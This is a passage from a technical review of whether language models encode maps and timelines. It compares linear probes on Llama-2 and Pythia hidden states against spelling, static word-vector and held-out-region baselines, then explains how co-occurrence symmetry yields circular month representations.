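With the ceiling set to 1, the largest Llama-2 recovers (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39 = 77% of the gap between floor and ceiling for world places. The published probes recover 63% to 77% across the world and US lists, so spelling doesn't explain those results. For New York, however, the smallest model's published score of 0.22 is below the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the largest model's 0.36 is within it. We can't tell from these scores whether the probe is reading a map of the city or the borough names and street numbers in the input.

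Garg's baseline uses the same random split as the published probes, so it benefits from shared spelling within countries and from names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" that contain their location. It shows how much of a score can be achieved without a language model, but not whether the rest reflects more than identifying the country. A model could recognise that an unfamiliar name is Norwegian and beat the baseline by a wide margin without representing how places are arranged in space.

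### Order within a country or century

Within-group correlation measures how well a probe places cities relative to others in the same country. The researcher subtracts each country's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlates what remains. Suppose the true latitudes of Seville, Madrid and Bilbao are 37, 40 and 43, and a probe predicts 50, 51 and 52. After subtraction, the true values are −3, 0 and 3 and the predictions are −1, 0 and 1, which gives a correlation of 1. The probe has put the cities too far north and too close together, but in the right order. An oracle that gives every Spanish city the same latitude scores 0.

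| Within-group correlation | Latitude, within countries | Longitude, within countries | Year of death, within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, group identity removed and probe refitted | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The groups have to be small enough. Within continents, Llama's correlation for latitude is an impressive 0.80, but the country oracle reaches 0.92.

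For the last row of the table, Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear function of the country label could predict, which amounts to subtracting each country's average hidden state. A new probe fitted to what remained had an R² of at most 0.01, but it ordered places within countries much better than the original probe did. Pythia's correlations rose even more, to 0.47 and 0.49.

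Removing information can't add knowledge of location, so the hidden states must already have contained this local order. Using it would have reduced the original probe's error only slightly, because about 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries. Fitting therefore favours weights that separate countries, even if those weights add noise within them. Once the country averages are removed, the probe can reduce its error only by predicting differences within countries.

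The near-zero R² is consistent with a correlation of 0.55 within countries. That correlation accounts for about 30% of the within-country variance, which is only 4% of the total variance, so even with perfect scaling the new probe could reach an R² of only about 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012.

The rise is some of the better evidence for a geographic direction that encodes more than which country a place is in. The refitted probe is a single linear function, so the same weights have to order places within many countries at once. But the same problem can recur within countries, since directions for Texas, Minnesota and other regions could also produce the order. Barenholtz kept the original random split, so towns near the test towns remained in the training set. A harder test would fit the local north–south direction on some countries and apply it to others.

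For historical figures, the correlation rises only from 0.12 to 0.13, so there is little sign that the original probe missed a finer timeline.

### Leaving out countries, centuries and types of item

Gurnee and Tegmark checked whether their probes were only building a map from country labels by fitting a series of probes, each with one country, state, borough, century, decade or year left out of the training set. They also left out whole types of item, such as one kind of place, to test whether the model uses the same coordinates for cities and lakes. The table gives average proximity errors for the largest Llama-2. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

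| Dataset | Block left out | Error if block included | Error if left out | Error if type included | Error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
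| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubles the error, but the predictions remain far better than chance. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to degrees. They acknowledge that the model may instead have a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders. If "West Africa" and "French-speaking" each have a direction in the model's activations, a probe trained without Senegal can still place it near Mali and Guinea.

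The average weights Luxembourg and Russia equally. Most held-out countries still have neighbours in the training set, so the test mainly shows whether the probe can interpolate. The same is true of held-out centuries, because everyone in them died within about 50 years of someone in the training set. That may be why the error for historical figures rises only from 0.115 to 0.119.

New York again does worst, with an error of 0.433, which is close to chance. This is consistent with Garg's conclusion that the published scores for New York don't establish a map.

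The tests that leave out a type support the claim that different kinds of places share coordinates, although Gurnee and Tegmark never left out the most common type in a dataset. The main exception is songs, films and books, where the rank correlation stays high when a type is left out, so the probe still orders the items but gets the offset wrong. These tests don't address the country problem, because a Spanish lake and a Spanish city could share a direction for Spain.

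### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz removed most of the nearby training examples by leaving out whole continents. For historical figures, he left out five blocks of death years, each with roughly the same number of people. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.19 for year of death.

| Continent left out | Median error, latitude | Median error, longitude |
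|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| None (random split) | 3° | 8° |

An R² of zero is a harsh baseline here because Barenholtz calculated R² over all the continents together. Scoring zero means doing as well as always guessing the average of the whole list, and a probe trained without one continent has no access to that average. With five equally large groups, each with nearly identical members, the average of the other four lies 5/4 as far from each group as the overall average does. Always guessing the average of the other four therefore gives squared errors 25/16 as large and an R² of 1 − 25/16 = −0.56. A score slightly below zero can therefore still reflect some information.

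Even so, the errors for continents are very large. Many places in the Americas lie around 90° west, so an error of 152° puts them near 60° east, roughly the average longitude of the other continents. The probe appears to have learned almost nothing that helps it place the Americas.

Holding out whole periods gives more mixed results. When the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training range, Llama's median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For the three blocks in between, the errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years under a random split. The 108-year error, for deaths from 1386 to 1599, is weak evidence because the average death year of everyone else is somewhere near 1400, and guessing it would give about as much error. The result for 1600 to 1814 is more convincing. Guessing the average there would give an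 error of more than 300 years, compared with 97 for Llama and 183 for static GloVe vectors. A linear probe on Llama can therefore interpolate across a two-century gap, though vocabulary shared with people on either side of the gap may be enough to make this possible.

### Does failed extrapolation count against a map?

Some of the failure could come from the labels. Imagine a model that stores every longitude θ perfectly on a circle, as (cos θ, sin θ). A researcher leaves out the Americas and fits a linear probe for θ in degrees to places spread evenly from 20° west to 180° east. The best fit is

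predicted longitude = 80 + 77 · sin(θ − 80°)

This probe has an R² of 0.98 on the training range. For New Orleans, at 90° west, it predicts about 67° east, a miss of 157°. Llama's actual median error for the Americas was 152.5°, so a perfect circle and no information about the Americas would give similar results on this test. In the imaginary model, a probe trained on the globe's x, y and z would place New Orleans correctly. The globe post tested on a random 20% of places, so it doesn't show whether such a probe would also do this in a real model.

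Errors in latitude are harder to explain by the curvature of a globe. The z coordinate on a globe is the sine of latitude, which is nearly linear over most inhabited latitudes. If the model stored a perfect globe, a linear probe fitted without Europe would misplace Europe by only a few degrees, but Llama's probe misses Europe by 34° and Oceania by 54°.

The fitting procedure is another possible explanation. Ridge regression shrinks a probe's coefficients least along directions in which the training places differ strongly. If the model has a weak direction for latitude and strong directions for individual countries, the probe will rely heavily on the country directions, which don't help on a new continent. Choosing λ with near neighbours still in the training set could make this worse. When Barenholtz removed country identity, results within countries improved, which shows that an ordinary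 probe can miss geographic information in this way.

Other work shows that the choice of probe can greatly change the measured error. For a model trained on shortest routes, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* reports that the average error rose from 3.01 to 18.68 when a linear probe replaced a nonlinear one. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) tested vectors that the AlphaEarth system computes from satellite data, leaving out one country's farms at a time. For Spain, the error was 633 km with ordinary linear regression, 372 km with ridge regression and 232 km with a small neural network. For Romania, the neural network did worst, at 1,515 km, though the test there had only two farms. A poor result with one probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

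The failures count against the claim that a linear function fitted in the usual way to some regions predicts latitude and longitude everywhere. We would expect that claim to hold if language models had a single linear axis for each coordinate and probes found it. The results are compatible with a curved map, several regional maps, or labels for countries and regions with no map. A test that held out whole continents, used globe labels and chose λ on whole unseen regions would narrow these options. If the probe still failed on latitude, the fit would be a less likely explanation.

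### A reporting checklist

| What to report | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The label: flat coordinates or points on a globe, and years on a linear or compressed scale | False errors at 180° and failures caused by the label's geometry |
| R², rank correlation, and median and 90th-percentile errors in kilometres or years | A single score that hides large misses, a wrong offset or poor typical accuracy |
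| Scores from spelling alone and from static vectors, on the same items and split | Credit to the model for what the name or word associations already reveal |
| The score of an oracle that knows only the country or century | Mistaking group labels for a map or timeline |
| Within-group correlation, before and after removing group identity and refitting | A probe that ignores local order because it contributes little to R² |
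| Random splits, then missing countries or centuries, then missing continents or periods | Confusing near neighbours or filled gaps with extrapolation |
| The score from always guessing the training average, for every block test | Reading a negative R² as proof that the probe learned nothing |
| How the researcher chose λ and the layer, and whether with whole blocks | Settings that suit familiar regions and fail on new ones |
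| Errors for each block, with the number of items | An average dominated by a few large or tiny groups |

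## How much of the result do static word vectors reproduce?

The probe's R² of 0.88 for world places on Llama-2-7B is evidence about the language model only if the same probe does worse on a simpler representation. Static word vectors are the obvious comparison because they encode word associations without processing the name in context. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't run this comparison on their lists.

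### What a baseline has to match

Scores from different studies can't show how much of the result static word vectors reproduce, because the test sets differ. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues used their best word vectors to place half of their test cities within 1,159 km of the true location. The figure for Llama-2-7B is 758 km. Konkol's test set consists of 316 cities with unambiguous one-word names, while the world list used for Llama-2-7B also contains lakes, counties and railway stations. A fair comparison needs the same names, divided in the same way into training and test sets.

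The comparison also has to handle missing names. GloVe has a vector for at least one word in 85% of the place names on the world list, and fastText in 92%. Names without a static vector tend to be obscure, so leaving them out only when scoring the static vectors would give those vectors an easier test. Barenholtz found that Llama-2-7B scores 0.89 on latitude for places that have a static entity vector and 0.70 for places that don't.

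Each representation should also get the same kind of probe, with its penalty chosen the same way. The number of dimensions has little effect here, since cutting Llama's 4,096 dimensions to 300 components lowers R² by only about 0.02.

Researchers use several baselines, and each tests a different explanation of a high score:

| Baseline | If it scores as well as the model, the result may come from |
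|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The flexibility of the probe |
| Untrained network | Information in the input that survives random processing |
| Input embeddings | What the model stores about each token before any layer combines them |
| Static word vectors | Associations of the words in the name |
| Static entity vectors | Associations of the particular person or place |

### Shuffled labels, random layers and input embeddings

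Shuffled labels are a weak baseline. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), probes for city locations missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 km on average with shuffled coordinates, compared with 2,600 to 4,600 km with the real coordinates. This gap shows that the representations contain some information about location, but even a rough guess at the continent would produce it.

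*Position* (2024) describes a linear probe that predicted coordinates from the last layer of an untrained network. The simulated inputs contained features related to location along with many random ones, so random processing can preserve a location that is already in the input. This argument is weaker for language models, whose input is a name.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to a pretrained language model, keeping its trained starting vectors but randomising the weights of all its layers 100 times. A probe for places still reaches an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. The real model scores about 25 standard deviations higher, which rules out chance, but the improvement could still be small if the randomised versions' scores vary little. The trained layers clearly add some information about location, but recognising more countries would be enough to produce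 the difference.

Barenholtz averaged the starting vectors, also called input embeddings, of all the tokens in a name. With Llama-2-7B, probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. A probe on the last token's starting vector had already explained about half of the variance in coordinates. The gain from averaging is large only for year of death, where R² rises from 0.31 to 0.52, presumably because first names and titles also carry information about when a person lived.

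Llama's layers raise these scores by a further 0.26 to 0.35, a gain that pooling the tokens can't explain. But averaging represents names poorly, because two fragments that mean little separately may identify a town together, and the average loses that combination.

### Word vectors before large language models

Researchers were predicting locations from word vectors well before Llama. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) took Word2Vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities and trained a regression model to predict hundreds of facts recorded in the database Freebase. They tested it on countries and cities that were not in its training data.

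Location was the easiest numerical fact about countries to predict. The typical error was 7% of the positions in a ranked list, compared with 30% for always guessing the average. For cities, distances between the predicted positions correlated at 0.88 with the true distances. The model predicted telephone codes well, because they follow geography, but did worse than guessing on numeric ISO country codes, which roughly follow the alphabet. Word vectors contain a number only if it is somehow connected to how people write about the place.

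Konkol and colleagues compared many collections of word vectors on a list of 440 cities. For each collection, they fitted a linear map from the vectors to points on a globe using 124 of the cities, then tested it on the rest. Mean errors ranged from 1,437 to 3,776 km, while random vectors gave 10,040 km. GloVe's mean error fell from 3,776 to 2,604 km when its vectors grew from 50 to 300 dimensions, and to 2,044 km with far more training text. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that counts which words appear in which documents, gave the best result.

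For most collections, about 90% of the cities had errors below roughly 2,500 km. Konkol and colleagues examined the extreme errors by hand and found that many came from names shared with someone or something more famous. "Kobe" appears in text about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and "Bismarck" in text about the German chancellor.

Liétard and colleagues were the first of these teams to compare word vectors with language models on the same cities. The table shows mean errors in kilometres for 20% of their 3,527 cities.

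| Probe | Word2Vec | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,447 | 3,077 | 3,686 | 4,498 |
| Nonlinear | 2,612 | 3,315 | 3,876 | 4,613 |

BERT-large performs best with the linear probe, and Word2Vec performs best with the nonlinear one. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models were not significantly better than Word2Vec, although the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

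The design put the language models at a disadvantage in several ways. Word2Vec was trained on 150 billion words of news, about 45 times as much text as BERT. The researchers averaged the language models' last four layers instead of searching for the best one. They also averaged over all the tokens in a name, which hurts GPT-2 in particular because its hidden state at the first token contains no information about the later ones.

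Their results for population depend even more on the probe. For cities, the linear probe on Word2Vec reduced squared error by 63% relative to shuffled labels, more than with any language model. With the nonlinear probe, the reduction was only 51%, less than with any language model. For countries, the linear probe on Word2Vec did worse than its shuffled control. These comparisons are fragile because squared error on raw populations depends mostly on the few largest, such as those of India and China.

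Gurnee and Tegmark object that earlier studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This fits Konkol's study of 440 cities but not the 2015 study, which covered 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88. They also attribute the disappointing results of Liétard and colleagues to the size of the models, a reasonable guess that Llama-2's high scores support. But those scores alone couldn't show how well word vectors would do on the new, much longer lists.

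The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to their paper in *muddles about models*, writing that it was "not even clear" that language models beat the older techniques studied in 2017.

### The same names and the same split

Barenholtz made the missing comparison for two of the six lists, world places and historical figures. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted ridge probes using Gurnee and Tegmark's split. Llama-2-7B reaches an R² of 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death.

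| Static vectors, averaged over the name | Coordinates, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Averaged word vectors thus reach between half and three-quarters of Llama's R² without processing the name in context. The comparison also answers Marcus, at least for these vectors, because Llama-2-7B beats GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41 on the same test items, depending on the target. The advantage remains reliable when Barenholtz resamples whole countries or centuries to allow for the similarity of items within a group.

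The spelling of a name is at least as informative as these averages. Garg's baseline, which counts short character sequences, reached 0.61 on the world list. For historical figures, he reports that the two Llama-2 probes close 46% and 58% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which implies that spelling alone scores about 0.60. fastText, the best of the three static collections here, also builds its vectors from character sequences. Some of what static vectors reproduce may therefore be the style of a name, such as a Norwegian ending or a Roman first name, rather than the contexts in which its words appear. A baseline that combined spelling with word associations would be harder to beat than either alone.

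Spelling is much less useful for songs, films and books. Garg's figures imply a baseline of at most 0.15 there, while the smallest Llama-2 scores 0.79. Barenholtz didn't test this dataset, so we don't know how much static vectors could account for on the one where spelling helps least.

### Vectors for particular people and places

Averaging word vectors causes Konkol's problem with Kobe on a larger scale. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns vectors for both words and the entities that Wikipedia articles describe, so the city of Kobe and the basketball player have separate vectors.

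The next table covers only the 5,984 places and 4,707 figures in the test set that have an entity vector. All the representations do better on this easier subset.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
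| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows are the most useful to compare because both kinds of vector come from the same text and training method. Using the entity's own vector instead of averaging the vectors of the words in its name raises R² by 0.13 to 0.18 for coordinates and by 0.15 for year of death. Much of the gap between averaged word vectors and language models disappears when the vector represents the right person or place.

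On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B but score about 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B. On year of death, they beat Pythia and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama. Matching Pythia is less impressive, since it is the weaker model. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that it trails Llama-2 mainly because it was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

### Subtracting what the word vectors predict

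Two representations can predict latitude equally well from different information. To find out how much the language models share with static word vectors, Barenholtz split the hidden states into two parts:

A = SB + (A − SB)

A contains the hidden states at one layer, with one row per name, and S contains the 300-dimensional static vectors of the same names. B is a table of weights for predicting A from S, fitted with ridge regression on the training names alone, without using the coordinates or dates. The product SB is the part of the hidden states that the static vectors can predict, and A − SB is the residual.

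If the words in a name reveal that a place is in Spain, the prediction SB will include whatever Llama's hidden states for Spanish names have in common, and subtracting SB removes it. The residual keeps whatever distinguishes this place from others in Spain, unless the static vectors can predict that too.

Barenholtz then fitted new probes to the residual. The ranges reflect the different static vectors and, for places, the two coordinates.

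| Probe | R², full hidden states | R², residual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

The subtraction removes up to a third of the variance in the hidden states, and removing that much might lower a probe's R² regardless of what was removed. Barenholtz therefore ran a control that removed random directions accounting for the same share of variance. A second control repeated the subtraction after giving each name another name's static vector, in case the regression itself caused the drop. Neither control had much effect on R², so the drop depends on the information in each name's own static vector.

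The drops are about as large as the R² that the static vectors reach alone, as one would expect if Llama's hidden states already contain nearly all the information about place and date in the word vectors. When Barenholtz appended the static vectors to the hidden states, R² rose by at most 0.01, which also supports this reading.

The overlap could still consist only of country and century labels, so Barenholtz removed those labels first. Within countries, Llama's hidden states then had a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining static structure lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For year of death within centuries, removing the remaining static structure lowered the correlation from a weak 0.13 to 0.03.

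Barenholtz concludes that the language models and the word vectors share mostly group membership, plus part of the order within countries. By the same numbers, most of Llama's local order is not linearly predictable from word vectors, though richer associations could still account for it. The entity vectors order places within countries better than averaged GloVe vectors do, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.07 for latitude, so subtracting the entity vectors' predictions would be a harder test.

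### How much do the remaining advantages count?

Entity vectors have an unfair advantage over a language model because someone has already worked out which Dallas County or which Kobe a name refers to. A language model has to infer this from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the world list, and draw on links chosen by its editors. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison is unequal. He presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right entity is known. The unfair advantage doesn't weaken that claim, but entity vectors can't show how a language model gets from a name to those associations.

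The entity vectors' R² is only 0.11 lower than Llama's, but their median error is more than three times as large: 2,448 km, roughly the distance from Madrid to Warsaw, compared with 758 km. Fixed associations therefore reproduce the broad layout of Llama's map much better than its detail.

Llama also orders places much better within continents. Its correlation for latitude is 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe, and its correlation for longitude is 0.50, compared with 0.14. Barenholtz replies that this mostly comes from knowing which country a place is in, as the country oracle showed, and he expects richer word associations to improve sorting by country. His reply doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Llama's correlation for latitude within countries is 0.35, well above GloVe's 0.06.

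Llama-2-7B and the entity vectors tie on dates, but Llama does better when whole periods are held out, with an R² of 0.19 compared with −0.27 for the entity vectors. It has no such advantage when whole continents are held out. Llama then scores −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. Llama may encode the order of periods in a way that generalizes better to an unfamiliar period, but its score is too low to establish that it has a general timeline.

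The word-vector baseline is also weaker than it could be. Averaging the vectors ignores word order, and Barenholtz didn't include latent semantic analysis, the method that did best in Konkol's comparison. A stronger static baseline might close more of the gap.

Larger language models could again widen the gap between them and static word vectors. Barenholtz tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest claims concern the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. That model's published R² is only 0.03 higher than the smallest model's for world places and 0.05 higher for historical figures, so using it would probably change the R² comparison little. Precision within countries and performance on unfamiliar periods could improve more, but R² under a random split would barely reflect either improvement.

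## How can word co-occurrence produce maps, timelines and circles?

Static word vectors can be used to predict where places are, even though they are trained only on which words appear near each other. Years before anyone probed a large language model, psychologists had made rough maps from counts of these co-occurrences without using any geographic coordinates.

### Cities in newspapers and in Middle-earth

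*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) starts from the idea that texts mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. The study used 50 large US cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph in a few million words, so direct counts would contain too many zeros. Latent semantic analysis avoids this by compressing a table of words and paragraphs into 300 numbers per word. Two cities then get similar vectors if they appear with the same words, even if they never appear together.

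Louwerse and Zwaan calculated the similarity of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They compared the plane's two axes with the cities' real coordinates only afterwards.

| Newspaper | Correlation, longitude | Correlation, latitude | Correlation, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
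| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are crude. Even the best axis accounts for only 37% of the variance in longitude. When 28 students from Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated at 0.81 with longitude and 0.83 with latitude.

The newspaper format might have contributed to the earlier result, since stories often open with a city and its state, and a shared "Tenn." could make Memphis and Nashville look alike. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis with a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so neither the newspaper format nor the compression explains the result. The number of times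 a newspaper mentioned a city also correlated with the city's population, at 0.61 to 0.85.

A map made this way has no fixed orientation. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) describes the lack of absolute locations as a general limit of the earlier work. A probe, by contrast, gets its orientation and its scale in degrees from the labels.

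Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the idea to Middle-earth, a fictional world with a consistent geography. Co-occurrences between city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude, although the text doesn't list coordinates. One likely reason is that the characters travel on foot, so the story tends to mention neighbouring places close together.

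### Words that track latitude and longitude

Barenholtz looked for individual words that a probe on static vectors might rely on. For each of 15,923 frequent English words, he measured how similar its GloVe vector was to the averaged vector of each of 33,500 place names. He correlated these similarities with the places' latitude and longitude.

| Direction | Words most similar to the names of places there |
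|---|---|
| East | learnt, organising, centred, privatisation |
| West | ucla, purdue, baylor, anaheim |
| South | mozambican, madagascar, australians, dengue |
| North | transcript, theorem, xerox, hastert |

The eastern words are British spellings, and the western ones come from American universities and cities. This makes sense because English-language texts about Europe, India or Australia, which all lie east of the Americas, often use British spelling. Barenholtz doesn't interpret the northern words, a mixture of academic terms, companies and politicians. He had excluded a list of country names and nationalities, but a few such words remain at the southern end.

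The strongest correlations reach 0.45, so a single word can account for about 20% of the variance in a coordinate. A linear probe can combine many such clues, because the match between a name's vector and a word's vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the name's vector. Most of these clues are coarse. British spelling, for example, helps to tell Leeds from Chicago but not from York. In line with this, Barenholtz found that removing the directions of country names from the vectors worsened the probe's predictions more than removing those of comparable random words.

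### From counts to word vectors

These studies show that co-occurrence contains geographic information, but they don't explain why word vectors should arrange months in a circle or years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all of these shapes from one property of co-occurrence counts.

The derivation begins with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

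PMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

P(i, j) is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the individual words. Suppose "ski" makes up one word in 10,000 and "December" one in 2,000. If the two were unrelated, they would form one pair in 20 million. If they form one in 5 million, they appear together four times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. PMI is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they appear together less often.

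For words that never appear together, PMI is minus infinity, which is awkward to work with. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a close substitute that always lies between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = 2 · (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1)

For "ski" and "December", M is 1.2. In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that training Word2Vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M(i, j). Words that appear together more often than chance get vectors that point in similar directions.

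The best vectors for this purpose come from the eigenvectors of M. Multiplying M by a list of values, one for each word, replaces each word's value with a weighted sum of all the words' values, where the weights are the entries in that word's row of M. The list is an eigenvector if this multiplies every value by the same number, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue, supplies one dimension of the word vectors. If the vectors have 300 dimensions, training keeps the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

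With enough dimensions, the vectors reproduce the whole table M, and the shape formed by the months depends only on the 12 × 12 part that relates months to each other. We can then find the shape by computing the eigenvectors of that part.

### Four seasons by hand

Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence, measured relative to chance, depends only on how far apart two items are in time or space. January and March should then have the same value as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both items by the same amount doesn't change the value. In English Wikipedia, months follow this rule closely. The values fall roughly exponentially with the interval between two months, except that a month's co-occurrence with itself doesn't fit the curve.

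An example with four seasons is small enough to solve by hand. Let each season have a value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Try the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives winter 1, summer −1 and the other two seasons 0. The new value for winter is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and for summer it is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. For spring and autumn, the contributions of winter and summer cancel (0.4 − 0.4 = 0). The result is the original list times 0.9, so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.9. The same procedure gives all four:

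| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | Nothing, since all seasons have the same value |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 | Winter from summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 | Spring from autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn |

The first eigenvector adds the same amount to every season, so subtracting the average before finding the principal components removes it. The two eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue 0.9 then become the first two components. After scaling, the four seasons lie on a circle in the right order, with winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67).

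The two eigenvalues are equal because shifting every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The same shift turns the eigenvector (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1), so the shifted list must also be an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues were unequal, the circle would be an ellipse.

The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the flat circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find the same shape in three-dimensional plots of the months and call it a "Calendar Pringle", after the crisp.

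### Why the eigenvectors are waves

The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. With twelve months or 365 days, the eigenvectors are again sine and cosine waves, with more points along each wave. A school identity explains why. For two neighbours at the same distance a on either side of x,

cos(k(x + a)) + cos(k(x − a)) = 2 · cos(ka) · cos(kx)

Here k sets how fast the wave oscillates. Translation symmetry gives the two neighbours the same weight, so together they contribute a multiple of the wave's own value at x. This holds at every distance, which means that the table can only rescale the wave. If C(a) is the entry for two items a steps apart, the eigenvalue is

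λ(k) = C(0) + 2C(1) · cos(k) + 2C(2) · cos(2k) + …

On a ring with an even number of items, the item exactly opposite counts only once. For the seasons, a wave that completes one cycle per year moves 90° per step, which gives 1 + 2 · 0.4 · cos(90°) + 0.1 · cos(180°) = 0.9, as before.

The formula also explains why the slowest waves usually come first. Neighbouring items have similar values in a slow wave, so their contributions add up, while in a fast wave they have opposite signs and partly cancel. This order depends on similarity falling with distance, which symmetry alone doesn't guarantee. If opposite seasons had a value of 0.4 and neighbouring ones only 0.1, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circle only 0.6.

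For similarity that falls exponentially with distance, Karkada and colleagues derive the size of each wave. On a ring with x running from −1 to 1, where σ measures how quickly similarity falls, the nth wave has the size

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

in the limit of many items, apart from a constant factor. With σ = 0.5, which is a quarter of the way around the ring, the wave with two cycles per year is 56% as large as the wave with one, and the wave with three is 39% as large. The first two components of the months therefore show a circle, and the later ones add smaller ripples.

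Years don't wrap around, so their waves must fit between two ends, and the number of cycles is no longer a whole number. The slowest wave broadly rises from the earliest year to the latest. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends. The two waves form an open loop similar to a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

On a map, the waves run in two dimensions. The slowest ones separate east from west and north from south, and faster ones add regional detail. If the places formed a regular grid that wrapped around at the edges, these waves would be exact eigenvectors.

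### How a linear probe straightens the waves

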